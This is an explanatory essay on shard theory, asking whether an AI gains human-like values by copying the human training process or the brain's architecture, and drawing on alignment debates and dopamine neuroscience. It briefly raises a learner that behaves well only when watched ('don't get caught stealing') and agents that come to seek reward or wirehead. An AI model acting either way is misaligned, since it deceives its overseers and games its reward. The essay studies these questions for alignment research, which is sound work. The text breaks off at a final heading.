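# Whether human-like values come from a similar training process or a similar architecture

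## What copying the training process means

AI alignment is research into how to make AI systems act on the goals and values that people want them to have. Nobody has written those values down in full, yet people acquire them while growing up, and most apply them to situations that no parent or teacher covered. An AI system that learned as people do might judge new cases as they do, or its makers might also have to build it like a brain.

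Shard theory is the best-known case for the first answer. In *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of twelve online posts, Pope, Turner and colleagues trace human values to learning within a single lifetime. They define a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations, and a shard as a set of such influences that grew from similar past rewards. Their usual example is a baby's taste for juice, but *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, uses friendship. A person tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, the innate brain circuits whose signals reinforce behaviour and thought. Credit assignment, the step that determines which earlier computations a reward strengthens, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, those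 thoughts incline the person to spend time with the friend again.

### What there is to copy

An engineer who wants to copy something from a person has at least six things to choose from.

- Architecture is the layout of a brain or network before learning: its units, their connections and the paths that signals can take.
- The learning rule is the procedure that changes those connections in response to experience. Most artificial networks use gradient descent, which shifts each connection strength slightly in the direction that lowers an error score.
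- The objective is the quantity that the learning rule pushes up or down, such as the error in a prediction.
- The reward source is whatever issues the signals that mark conduct as good or bad.
- The learning history is everything a learner has experienced and received reward or correction for, in order.
- The finished state is the set of connection strengths that the learner ends up with.

The training process consists of the learning rule, the objective, the reward source and the learning history. Copying it means reproducing all four, without specifying the architecture, in the hope that the trained system ends up in a similar state.

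Three kinds of system illustrate different forms of copying. A brain emulation would be a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, including its architecture and learned state. A language model first learns to predict human text (pretraining), and its developers then shape its behavior with examples and rewards (post-training). The third system, a thought experiment, is a network that goes through something like a human childhood.

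| Shared with a person? | Brain emulation | Language model | Network with a human-like upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | No | No |
| Learning rule | Yes, if the simulation goes on learning | No, gradient descent | Probably not, gradient descent again |
| Objective | Yes | Partly: prediction, but mainly of text | Largely, if it predicts sights, sounds and bodily states |
| Reward source | Yes | No: human ratings, or a model that imitates them | Only if designers build counterparts to the innate circuits |
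| Learning history | Yes, up to the moment of copying | Only the written traces of many lives | Largely |
| Finished state | Yes, at the moment of copying | No | No |

None of the three shares the brain's substrate, the physical material and dynamics that implement learning. A successful emulation would show that the substrate can change without loss, but we would learn little from it about the rest of the list, because an emulation copies nearly all of it at once. The dispute is about the other two columns, where only some parts match.

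### Reward, prediction and generalization

Reinforcement learning is learning from signals of better and worse. A dog that gets a treat for sitting will sit more often. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Pope described a second stage, in which a sound that always comes before the treat eventually becomes rewarding itself, and the owner can train with the sound alone.

Self-supervised learning is learning by predicting parts of one's own input, without outside labels or rewards. Anyone who has heard enough English expects "pepper" after "salt and" without being taught to. Pope thinks the brain predicts input from all of its senses this way, over several timescales at once, and that most cognition in both people and neural networks comes from such prediction. In his view, a smaller amount of reinforcement learning then steers what the system has learned.

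An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit its experience equally well. For example, when a parent points at a white rabbit and says "rabbit", the child takes the word to mean the animal, although "white" and "long ears" would fit just as well.

Value generalization is the same problem applied to conduct. It concerns how a learner extends its values to situations unlike those in which it learned them. In a chatroom conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime theorist of AI risk, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child might learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing". Both rules fit every punishment so far, and they lead to different behavior only when nobody is watching. Alexander said that most children acquire at least some real aversion to stealing, and he asked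 whether an AI system would too.

Alexander and Yudkowsky disagreed about why children learn not to steal. Alexander suggested an explanation that requires no inborn moral machinery. A five-year-old tries the rule "don't steal if you'll get caught", but five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so the rule keeps failing. The child settles on "never steal" and doesn't reconsider it later in life. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people lack inborn machinery for something as old as theft and detection. If Alexander is right, that is a problem for anyone who hopes to raise a machine like a child, because a learner that could hide its thefts from the start would draw different lessons from the same parents.

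### From Turing's child machine to shard theory

The proposal to educate a machine instead of programming it is almost as old as the computer. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganised machine", which education then organises. He designed a simple learner on this principle. *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) explains how it worked. The machine has a table of what to do in each of its states, but many entries are blank. When it meets a blank, it fills in a random value and marks it as tentative. A pleasure signal from the trainer makes all tentative entries permanent, and a pain signal erases them. Credit assignment is crude, because a pleasure signal confirms even the tentative entries that had nothing to do with the success.

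Turing (1950) made the well-known proposal to write a program for a child's mind and then teach it. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and he estimated that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write one directly. He observed that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the better ones, playing the role of natural selection but working faster.

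Turing did not expect the copy to be exact. A machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and other children would make fun of it at school. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He also argued that if rewards and punishments are the only channel, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them applied. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would take a great many blows. The machine would therefore also need "unemotional" channels, such as language. In Pope's account, prediction supplies most of the learning and reward steers it, which addresses the same limit.

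Turing wanted to produce intelligence and did not consider whether the grown machine would share its teachers' values. Later writers took up that question. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed machines that would first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and would then receive reward whenever people were happy. He specified the source of the reward but said very little about the learning history. Yudkowsky quoted and attacked the proposal in *Magical Categories*.

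The first shard theory post, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment" (Turner and Pope, July 2022), argues for starting with how people form values rather than with theories of idealised agents that nobody has ever observed. Human beings are generally intelligent, and they come to care about things in the real world, such as their families. Some process in each person's life brings this about, so the question of how it works certainly has an answer.

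An early objection was that evolution selected people for empathy and will not do the same for AI systems. Defenders replied that selection explains how a learning process came to exist, but not how that process produces empathy in one person's lifetime. This reply is fair but incomplete. The Wright brothers did not have to re-evolve birds, but they did have to find out which features of a bird keep it in the air. The features that produce human values are still in dispute.

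### Repainting the picture

On AXRP, Pope argues for copying the training process, rather than working out what people value and training a system towards that, because we may not know which features matter. He compares this to making the best possible replica of a classical painting. A printed photograph would match the colours far more exactly than a second painting by someone looking at the original. But if what mattered was the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, the photograph would have none of it, while the second painting would have some, even though nobody told the painter to include it.

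Pope compares human values to a painting whose important features nobody can list. He worries about "unknown unknowns", the parts of what people want, or of how they reflect on it, that a designer would not think to specify. He cites Yudkowsky's argument that leaving out a single ingredient, such as boredom, could ruin the result. A designer can put anything measurable into a training objective. For the rest, Pope thinks that repeating what caused human values gives the best chance of getting them at least partly right.

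Filan replied that a good camera is much easier to obtain than the skill to paint well, and that it gives fine control over every detail. Similarly, an engineer who specifies a system's behaviour directly might control the measurable parts far better than one who raises the system and hopes it turns out well. Pope conceded that the analogy breaks down here. He defended his preference on practical grounds, since no other method comes close to deep learning at producing capable systems, and so engineers have no equivalent of the camera. Filan then suggested that people stay involved during training and steer the half-trained system towards whatever they want, so that all of their desires remain available to consult. Pope doubted that any process can aim a system at an arbitrary goal this way, because he thinks goals are products of learning and do not simply mirror the training objective.

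The comparison has a weakness that neither of them raised. A painter who copies a painting has the same kind of hands and eyes as the original artist, so the copy repeats both the process and the "architecture". Its success would not show which of the two preserved the texture. Taken at face value, the argument from unknown unknowns supports copying as much as possible, including the layout of the brain. Pope needs further claims to justify copying only the training process.

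### The argument and its critics

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows:

1. People learn most of their values during life. Genes set up the learning and specify few values directly.
2. Reinforcement and prediction, both fairly simple, do most of that learning.
3. Artificial networks learn in relevantly the same way.
4. Differences in architecture matter little to the values that result.
5. So a network with a similar learning history would generalize its values much as a person does.

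Yudkowsky rejects the first premise. He holds that upbringing selects from parts that evolution has already supplied. In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he compares raising an AI with loving parents to pulling a lever with no machinery behind it. Pope also gives genes a large role, and his starting guess for any given trait is that genes and environment each contribute about half. But he claims that genes act mainly by setting the reward circuitry, which then shapes values together with the person's experiences.

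*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) criticizes the second premise more mildly. It finds that the theory fits what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make value learning depend less on particular situations. Pope says only that the two processes cover most of human learning. Infants' probable tendency to look at faces more than at other things, for example, is part of neither process but affects what they learn later.

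The shard theorists are ambitious about the third premise. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) presents a single account of how rewards relate to learned values, intended to cover both people and artificial learners. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to build brain-like AI safely, largely agrees with Pope on the first two premises, and Pope cites his fifteen posts on the brain as support for them. But Pope describes Byrnes as wanting to imitate the brain's own mechanisms, while Pope looks for general principles of reinforcement learning. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022) likewise proposes finding out why people can trust some other people, and copying the algorithms responsible.

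Yudkowsky rejects both the third and fourth premises. Alexander asked him whether a network with the brain's size and structural parameters would learn "don't steal" if an engineer fed it the same data. Alexander expected the answer to be yes, perhaps even as a matter of logic. Yudkowsky said it was obviously no, and said of a human lifetime's experience, "That dataset ain't even formatted right for gradient descent." He argued that evolution spent millions of generations selecting compact wiring instructions, which then learn from a childhood by their own methods. Training by gradient descent has no such earlier stage.

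Alexander and Yudkowsky were answering slightly different questions. Alexander had stipulated the same structural parameters, but Yudkowsky replaced that condition with gradient descent when he restated the question. So his "no" applies to the network with a human-like upbringing, in the third column of the table. It leaves open what would happen if an engineer could also copy the inborn wiring and the brain's learning rule.

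Pope defends the fourth premise but accepts that the distances between brain regions and the amount of noise in neurons affect which algorithms a brain learns easily, and so probably affect its values. He believes the data matter much more.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is open to a different kind of doubt. People behave well partly because other people hold them to it. *Alignment is social* (2025) describes the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies as getting self-interested people to act for the good of others. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that AI systems remain outside the norms and institutions that constrain people. On this view, a network could acquire a person's exact values and still act differently because it would not face the same neighbours, courts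 and employers.

The fifth step also leaves open how "similar" the training process must be. Filan asked why the shard theorists were not trying to reproduce human childhoods, as their theory seemed to recommend. Pope answered that current practice, which mixes self-supervised and reinforcement learning, is already very close to what the brain does, and that experiments on training at anything like the brain's scale cost too much. He expected most further changes he could think of to make little difference, and some to do harm. A person can change their morality by thinking about moral philosophy in private, with no outward sign. Pope preferred that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, changed its parameters only when developers ran a training step on inputs and outputs they could inspect.

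These are reasonable grounds for not building an artificial nursery, but they fit badly with the painting analogy. Pope wanted to repeat the causes of human values because nobody can list everything that matters in those values. But he can't dismiss the remaining differences between brain and network without knowing which causes matter, and that requires separate evidence about each part of the process.

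## How reinforcement builds values tied to situations

Reinforcement is the part of the training process that shard theory describes in most detail. Pope and Turner start from three assumptions about the brain:

1. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random. Genes set its large-scale layout, but experience has to form most of the fine wiring within each region.
2. The brain does self-supervised learning, on its own thoughts as well as on what it senses.
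3. The brain does reinforcement learning, using signals from innate reward circuitry in the brainstem and midbrain. Pope and Turner suspect that the basic algorithm is crude, and that people learn to assign credit more cleverly as they grow.

On AXRP, Filan described the newborn cortex as more or less scrambled. Pope replied that genes do specify its structure at birth, but with very little information about behaviour. He compared this to initialization, the choice of a network's connection strengths before training begins. He also allowed for some circuits that genes specify exactly.

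### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to want juice. A newborn can grasp and suck by reflex but knows nothing about juice pouches. By luck, the baby gets hold of one and some juice reaches her mouth. Her brain's sugar-sensitive circuits issue reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever brain activity came just before, including the activity that moved her hand towards the pouch. After a few repetitions, seeing a pouch within reach makes her grab it. This first juice shard is hardly more than a reflex, and it has no effect when no pouch is in sight.

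Meanwhile, self-supervised learning gives the baby a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets her predict what will happen. She learns that things behind her are still there and that turning her head brings them into view. One day she turns round, finds the pouch she dropped, and drinks. Reward now strengthens turning as well as grabbing. Later she learns longer sequences, such as crawling to the kitchen because she remembers a pouch on the table. By this stage the shard influences which plans she carries out, and either seeing juice or thinking about it can activate the shard.

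Several shards are usually active at once. If the pouch is on the table and her father is holding out his arms at the door, one shard makes her more likely to go to the table and another to the door. Pope and Turner describe shards as "bidding" for plans, meaning only that each shard raises the chance of plans that the world model predicts will lead to the thing it formed around. Much simpler brains settle conflicts in a similar way. In the lamprey, an eel-like fish, separate regions of the forebrain handle actions such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, deeper in the brain, which lets the strongest one through.

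Pope thinks values also affect which plans come to mind. Someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would get her out too. Filan objected that what comes to mind also depends on what is easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope partly agreed. He thinks values differ from other planning habits mainly because we and other people endorse them. A programmer would happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but wants to remain a good person. This distinction is sensible, but the theory's definition leaves it out, so if a value is any influence on decisions that is active in some situations, a preference for Python is a value too.

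### One rewarded act

A learner with only two options, helping and not helping, is enough to show how a reward ties a value to a situation. Let x be a list of features of the situation, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let w be a list with one weight for each feature. The probability of helping is

p = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w·x is the sum of the weights of the features that are present, and σ turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the learner helps and receives a reward r, its weights change by

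Δw = η r (1 − p) x,

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. This is a simple policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions. The term (1 − p)x is the gradient of log p, so the change moves the weights in the direction that makes helping more likely. The change is small when the learner would almost certainly have helped anyway. The weights of absent features don't change at all.

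Suppose the features are "child in need" and "face in view", the weights start at 0, and η and r are both 1. A child falls over in front of the learner. Both features are present, so the probability of helping is p = σ(0) = 0.50. The learner happens to help and receives the reward, so each weight rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. When the same scene occurs again, the weights add up to 1 and the probability of helping is σ(1) = 0.73. If a child in need is out of sight, only the first feature is present, and the probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62.

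Further rewards continue the pattern:

| Learning history | Probability of helping a child in view | Probability of helping a child out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One rewarded act, child in view | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Two rewarded acts, both with the child in view | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| One rewarded act with the child in view, then one with the child out of sight | 0.80 | 0.71 |

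The learner never receives a penalty for ignoring distant children. Its concern for them grows, but more slowly than its concern for children it can see. The exact numbers depend on how the learner encodes the scene.

Pope and Turner explain human altruism in the same way. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, most people agree they would ruin expensive clothes to save a child drowning in a pond in front of them, yet few give the same amount of money to save a child abroad. According to shard theory, most rewards for kindness come in the presence of the person who benefits, such as when a sibling stops crying or a friend smiles. The resulting shards respond strongly to faces and visible distress, but only weakly to a report of a distant famine.

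Shard theory also explains obedience by the situation a person is in. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many ordinary people obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. On this account, the laboratory activated shards that had formed over years of reward for doing what teachers and other authorities asked, so these people need not have been secretly cruel. Fewer people obeyed when the victim was in the same room, which fits the account well, because seeing the victim should more strongly activate the shards against hurting others.

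Similarly, a shop window full of sweets tempts someone by activating a shard that has no effect at home. Lawrence Chan, who summarised shard theory in nine theses, gives the example of a "be healthy" shard that steers him away from the candy store so that the candy shard never becomes active.

### Why the baby wants juice

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against taking literally the textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. If a learner literally wanted to maximise reward, the baby would want reward and treat juice as a means to it, and a clever adult would look for ways to stimulate their own reward circuitry directly (wireheading). Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward.

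Turner's example is pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "It'll be fun to hang out with my friends" and "The pizza shop is nearby". None of these thoughts is about reward. Suppose the two-choice learner also has a third feature, "I expect this to be rewarding". Under the update rule, that feature's weight grows as fast as the others if the feature is present when the learner acts, but stays at zero if it is absent, however large the reward. Turner accepts that a person who keeps thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be can come to care about reward itself, but he sees this as only one of many ways values can develop.

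Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't specifically favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for caring about anything that reliably goes with it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it puts trash in a bin, then robots that care about trash do as well as robots that care about reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but didn't produce animals that aim at reproductive success itself. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms do converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner thinks the conditions of these proofs never hold in the real world, because if they did, a person's learning algorithm would eventually lead them to cross the world for cocaine they had never tried.

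An agent that already cares about something other than reward also has a reason to avoid wireheading. If a robot values tidy rooms and understands that pressing its own reward button would make it value the button, it will expect pressing the button to lead to less tidying. Turner thinks this is why most people don't wirehead.

Rats do wirehead when they can. Rishika Bose, who posted *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* under the name ErisApprentice, describes rats with an electrode in the septum, a region connected to the reward system. They ignored food and water and pressed a lever that activated the electrode until they were exhausted. This is compatible with Turner's account, since a rat that presses the lever by chance can't foresee what the habit will do to it. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until it can model the effects of pressing it, and keeping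 cocaine away from babies for the same reason.

Turner's argument is weaker for people than for simple artificial learners. He grants that some people strongly value reward itself and that many value it weakly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, offered either the pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. If pleasure counts as reward, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. Turner doubts that pleasure is the same thing as the brain's learning signal, but says he doesn't know how the two are related.

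In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which strengthen actions without using a world model to plan. People do plan with one at least some of the time. Commenting on *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, a researcher with a 23-year career in computational cognitive neuroscience argued that people are also good at predicting what will bring them reward. A more advanced system with that ability, and some way to reflect on it, would probably work out what reward is and start aiming at it. Turner has since acknowledged a further problem with language models. They are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can be present, and gain strength, from the first step.

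Turner's argument therefore implies that a reinforcement learner need not want reward. How often learners do want it depends on what they are thinking when the rewards arrive.

### What dopamine signals

In the shard account, something in the brain must serve as r in the update rule. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release in the striatum and elsewhere. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In monkeys, the neurons fired when a drop of juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice then did not arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

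In the usual formula, the error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where V is the total future reward that the animal expects in a given state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the two-choice learner, δ would take the place of r. A child who fully expects praise for helping would then learn nothing more from the praise, even if it keeps coming.

*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the current view, but also reviews evidence that prediction errors contribute to much more than attaching a value to a cue. The basic link between dopamine and reinforcement is well supported. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers used light to activate an animal's dopamine neurons just after it acted, which led the animal to repeat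 the action more often. When researchers suppressed the neurons instead, natural rewards stopped reinforcing behavior.

Researchers disagree about exactly what the dopamine signal carries. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back. After an important event, such as a reward, the animal works out the cause by checking which cues have come before such rewards more often than chance would explain. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, part of the striatum, in mice, and designed eleven tests for which their account and the prediction-error account lead to different predictions.

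In the simplest test, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the dopamine response to sugar should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect it there. Instead, the response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the rise can't have come from slowly learning to like sugar.

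In another test, a sound came three seconds before the sugar. The prediction-error account implies that the dopamine response to the sound and the mice's anticipatory licking should develop together, but the dopamine response appeared long before the licking. When Jeong and colleagues later stopped giving sugar after the sound, the mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the sound kept triggering dopamine.

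Jeong and colleagues concluded that dopamine release in this region does not convey reward prediction errors. Their account reproduces many classic findings in simulation, which would explain why earlier experiments seemed to confirm the standard view. But a later experiment by Qian and colleagues supports forward prediction. They weakened the link between a cue and a reward by adding extra rewards, and the link weakened more when the extra rewards came without a cue than when another cue preceded them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward-looking account, and the dispute is still open. The paper suggests that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, so that every reward that follows either cue helps protect the original link.

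The timing of rewards matters for anyone who wants to copy a learning history. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that how much mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards, and explains this with a backward-looking model. By that rule, ten rewards spread over an hour teach a mouse as much as a hundred in the same hour. In the two-choice learner, the learning rate η would have to grow with the time between rewards. Artificial networks don't normally adjust their learning rate this way, so a network that received the same rewards as a child could still learn a very different amount from each one than the child does.

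### Learning by repetition

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied a dopamine signal that seems unrelated to reward. Mice poked their noses into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and went to the left or right port depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine responded strongly to reward in the ventral striatum, at the bottom of the striatum, but responded mainly to movement towards the opposite side of the body in the tail, at the back.

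Greenstreet and colleagues call this second signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound. It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound, but it didn't respond significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail at the moment of choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make the same choice after the same sound. The mice didn't seek out or avoid places where they received this stimulation, so it apparently reinforced the choice without being pleasant.

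Repetition can't teach the task by itself. In a computer model, a learner with only action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because it only repeated its earlier random choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and a learner with both mastered it faster. The mice showed a similar pattern. Inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on their choices early in training, but had a growing effect once they were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. Reward seems to establish a response, and repetition then makes it stable. In primates, associations of this kind in the corresponding brain region last for more than 100 days without reinforcement.

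The two-choice learner has a rough equivalent. Since p is the probability of helping in a given situation, 1 − p measures how unexpected helping is. Removing reward from the update rule leaves Δw = η(1 − p)x, which strengthens helping simply because the learner did it. With η = 0.2, one unrewarded act of helping raises the probability of helping in the same scene from 0.50 to 0.55.

Reinforcement and prediction are less distinct than Pope and Turner's three assumptions suggest. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in two parts of the striatum in rats, in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*. In both parts, dopamine release tracked errors in predicting rewards and errors in predicting cues that had no value to the rats.

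Shard theory is compatible with all of these findings. It needs innate circuits to issue some signal that strengthens recent thoughts and actions in the kind of situation where they occurred, but that signal doesn't have to be a reward prediction error carried by dopamine. The experiments with light support this on either account of dopamine. The story about juice, however, leaves out the action prediction error. If people learn as these mice do, a lasting disposition depends on what a person has repeatedly done as well as on what reward followed, and an engineer who copied only the rewards would leave out part of the process. But all of these results come from animals doing simple tasks, and a mouse's habit of turning left is very different from a human value.

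### Facts the theory explains, and one it doesn't

Most of the theory's successes are explanations of things psychologists already knew, such as people's greater concern for those nearby. An innate reaction to visible distress would explain that concern just as well. A better test would compare people who were rewarded growing up for helping distant strangers with people who were rewarded mostly for helping face to face. In the table above, the gap between near and far is 14 percentage points after two rewarded acts in view, and 9 points when one of the two acts helps a child out of sight. If the shard account is right, real people should show a similar difference.

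Pope and Turner think that many human biases are products of the learning process and the environment, including the sunk-cost effect, which is the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already put into it. They acknowledge that an experiment on this effect in pigeons counts against their theory. Pigeons are a useful check because, unlike people, they haven't been praised for finishing what they started. A single experiment doesn't refute a theory this broad, but it deserves more weight than another familiar fact that fits the theory.

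A defender named Martin, commenting on Bose's essay, derived a more distinctive prediction. Deafness can come from a defect in the ear or in the brain. If experience shapes values and the brain's structure affects them only through experience, both kinds of deafness should influence values in the same way. This could be tested on real people, but he cited no data.

The theory also leaves out much of how people acquire values, including imitation, culture and moral reasoning. Bose notes that children start imitating other people as babies, and thinks that most of the concepts behind our long-term plans come from what others have told or shown us. A child can grow up dreading hell without any experience of hell to learn from. Pope and Turner could reply that approval from parents reinforces such beliefs, but that would only help explain which of other people's ideas a child adopts, and very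 little about what those ideas contain.

### Control from the top down

Bose mainly objects that conditioning, or learning responses through reward and punishment, is only one of several kinds of human learning, and that shard theory neglects deliberate control. Research on attention illustrates the point. One brain network detects things that stand out because of past experience, emotion or brightness, while another directs attention according to a person's current goals, such as following a lecture. The two interact, so the smell of smoke can break a listener's concentration.

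Some of this research supports shard theory. In experiments that Anderson and colleagues published in 2016, people searched for circles of particular colours, and some colours earned them money. Those colours later captured their attention immediately, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. This is what one would expect if reward builds responses to particular cues. But people also direct their attention on purpose. For example, someone who reaches for a carton of juice in the office fridge may stop when they realise it belongs to a colleague who would be upset.

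Chan tries to cover cases like this with a "be healthy" shard, treating the restraining thought as one more shard with its own history of rewards. Bose answers that if such plans reliably won, nobody would need to go on a diet. Both accept that impulses and plans compete, but they disagree about where the plans come from. Bose thinks conscious thought can connect experiences from very different situations and combine them into one outlook. Yet Bose also describes conscious thought as an occasional interference rather than the driver of most behaviour, which leaves much of behaviour for shard theory to explain.

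The neuroscientist in the comments was harsher, and thought the theory was right about artificial reinforcement learners but importantly wrong about people. On this view, people have explicit goals, which they choose through a separate process, and shards can't hide complicated predictions from one another, because such predictions pass through consciousness. If this is correct, human rewards alone would not give a network human values. It would also need some counterpart to the process by which people choose their goals.

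Bose also suspects that brain structure matters more than shard theorists suggest. Dogs have most of the same brain parts as people, but Bose expects that a dog with a person's experiences would still have quite different values. Martin replied that the comparison makes little sense, because a dog can't have a person's experiences. Bose then asked about a person with a dog's brain. Martin agreed that this creature's values would differ from ours, because it would find different tastes and smells rewarding and its weaker abilities would lead to different experiences. For example, if it never learned to read, it would not value reading.

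Martin argued that once the reward signals and abilities are the same, the remaining differences in architecture matter little. On this view, the brain's innate structure can still strongly influence values, but only through what the brain finds rewarding and what it is able to do.

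## What the genome contributes to the reward signal

If Martin is right, an engineer who wants a learner with human values has to copy what people find rewarding from birth. Pope's examples of innate rewards are simple, such as sugar and perhaps a smiling face. But people also enjoy helping a friend and resent a cheat, and it is much less obvious how genes could make the brain produce a reward or punishment signal in those cases.

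### Concepts without a fixed address

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner argues that genes mostly can't tie reward directly to learned concepts. He starts with an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody can know in advance which connections will encode it, or how. So the engineer can't write a program before training that looks inside the trained network and counts the trees the AI believes exist.

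If the cortex starts out random, a person's concept of death will form wherever learning happens to put it. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that connects to the "death" neurons and triggers fear.

The sense organs are different, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the retina are in predictable places. Turner allows for an innate circuit that receives those signals, responds to cute faces and triggers reward, but he rules out innate circuits that detect when someone is thinking about their family, cheating on a partner, or dealing with a person of higher status. He infers that our values and biases about such things come from fairly simple innate circuits and a great deal of learning.

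Turner considers one way around the problem, which is for genes to specify a circuit that checks a particular place in the brain for thoughts about people. This could work if everyone's brain learned to detect edges first, then shapes, then people, and stored each in roughly the same place relative to the others. But the brains of people who are blind from birth are organized very differently, so the circuit would check the wrong place. Blind people would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit provides, and they don't. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but there may be other ways to find a concept.

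Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. It is possible to find a learner's concepts in advance, and genes do so.
2. Genes find them by some method that engineers can't copy for AI.
3. Genes can't directly address the vast majority of interesting concepts and events in the human mind.

Turner thinks the last is by far the most likely. He first put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at 4%, and raised it to about 8% after a conversation with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s debate about newly hatched chicks. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate. His critic Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chicks had made inside the egg. The debate is a good reason not to call a behaviour innate too quickly, but it is weak evidence about which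 concepts genes can reach. The 3% is Turner's personal judgement, and no measurement supports it.

### Finding a concept by other means

One commenter called Turner's essay influential but confused. The commenter argued that evolution had built many control circuits before the cortex existed, and that newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the bodily signals those circuits use. On this view, new concepts are tied to the old circuits from the start. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the body's fear response.

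Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The example shows that a thought can trigger an old circuit, but it isn't evidence of such access, because anyone who has learned that weapons hurt people might react the same way.

Another reply is that genes could pick out a concept by giving a few examples. If they encoded ten rough images of trees, a circuit in the mature brain could find the neurons that respond most strongly to all ten, wherever those neurons are. Similarly, genes might pick out death as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops a lion from being dangerous. These clues don't define death exactly, but they may be enough to select the right concept.

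Turner doesn't rule this out, but he compares it to proposals for aligning AI that sound plausible and would probably fail if anyone tried them. The fear of death also has a simpler explanation. Children often have to be told that a dead person isn't just asleep, and once they understand, they can see that death would end almost everything else they care about.

Genes could also build a cruder circuit that stores the face an infant sees most often and issues reward whenever that face appears. It would usually respond to a parent, including an adoptive one. Turner could accept this, because the circuit responds to a face without using the learned concept of a family. But for anyone who wants to copy the reward source, this circuit matters as much as a true "family detector" would, because without it a network could go through the same childhood and get no reward from seeing its mother.

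### Rats that look for salt

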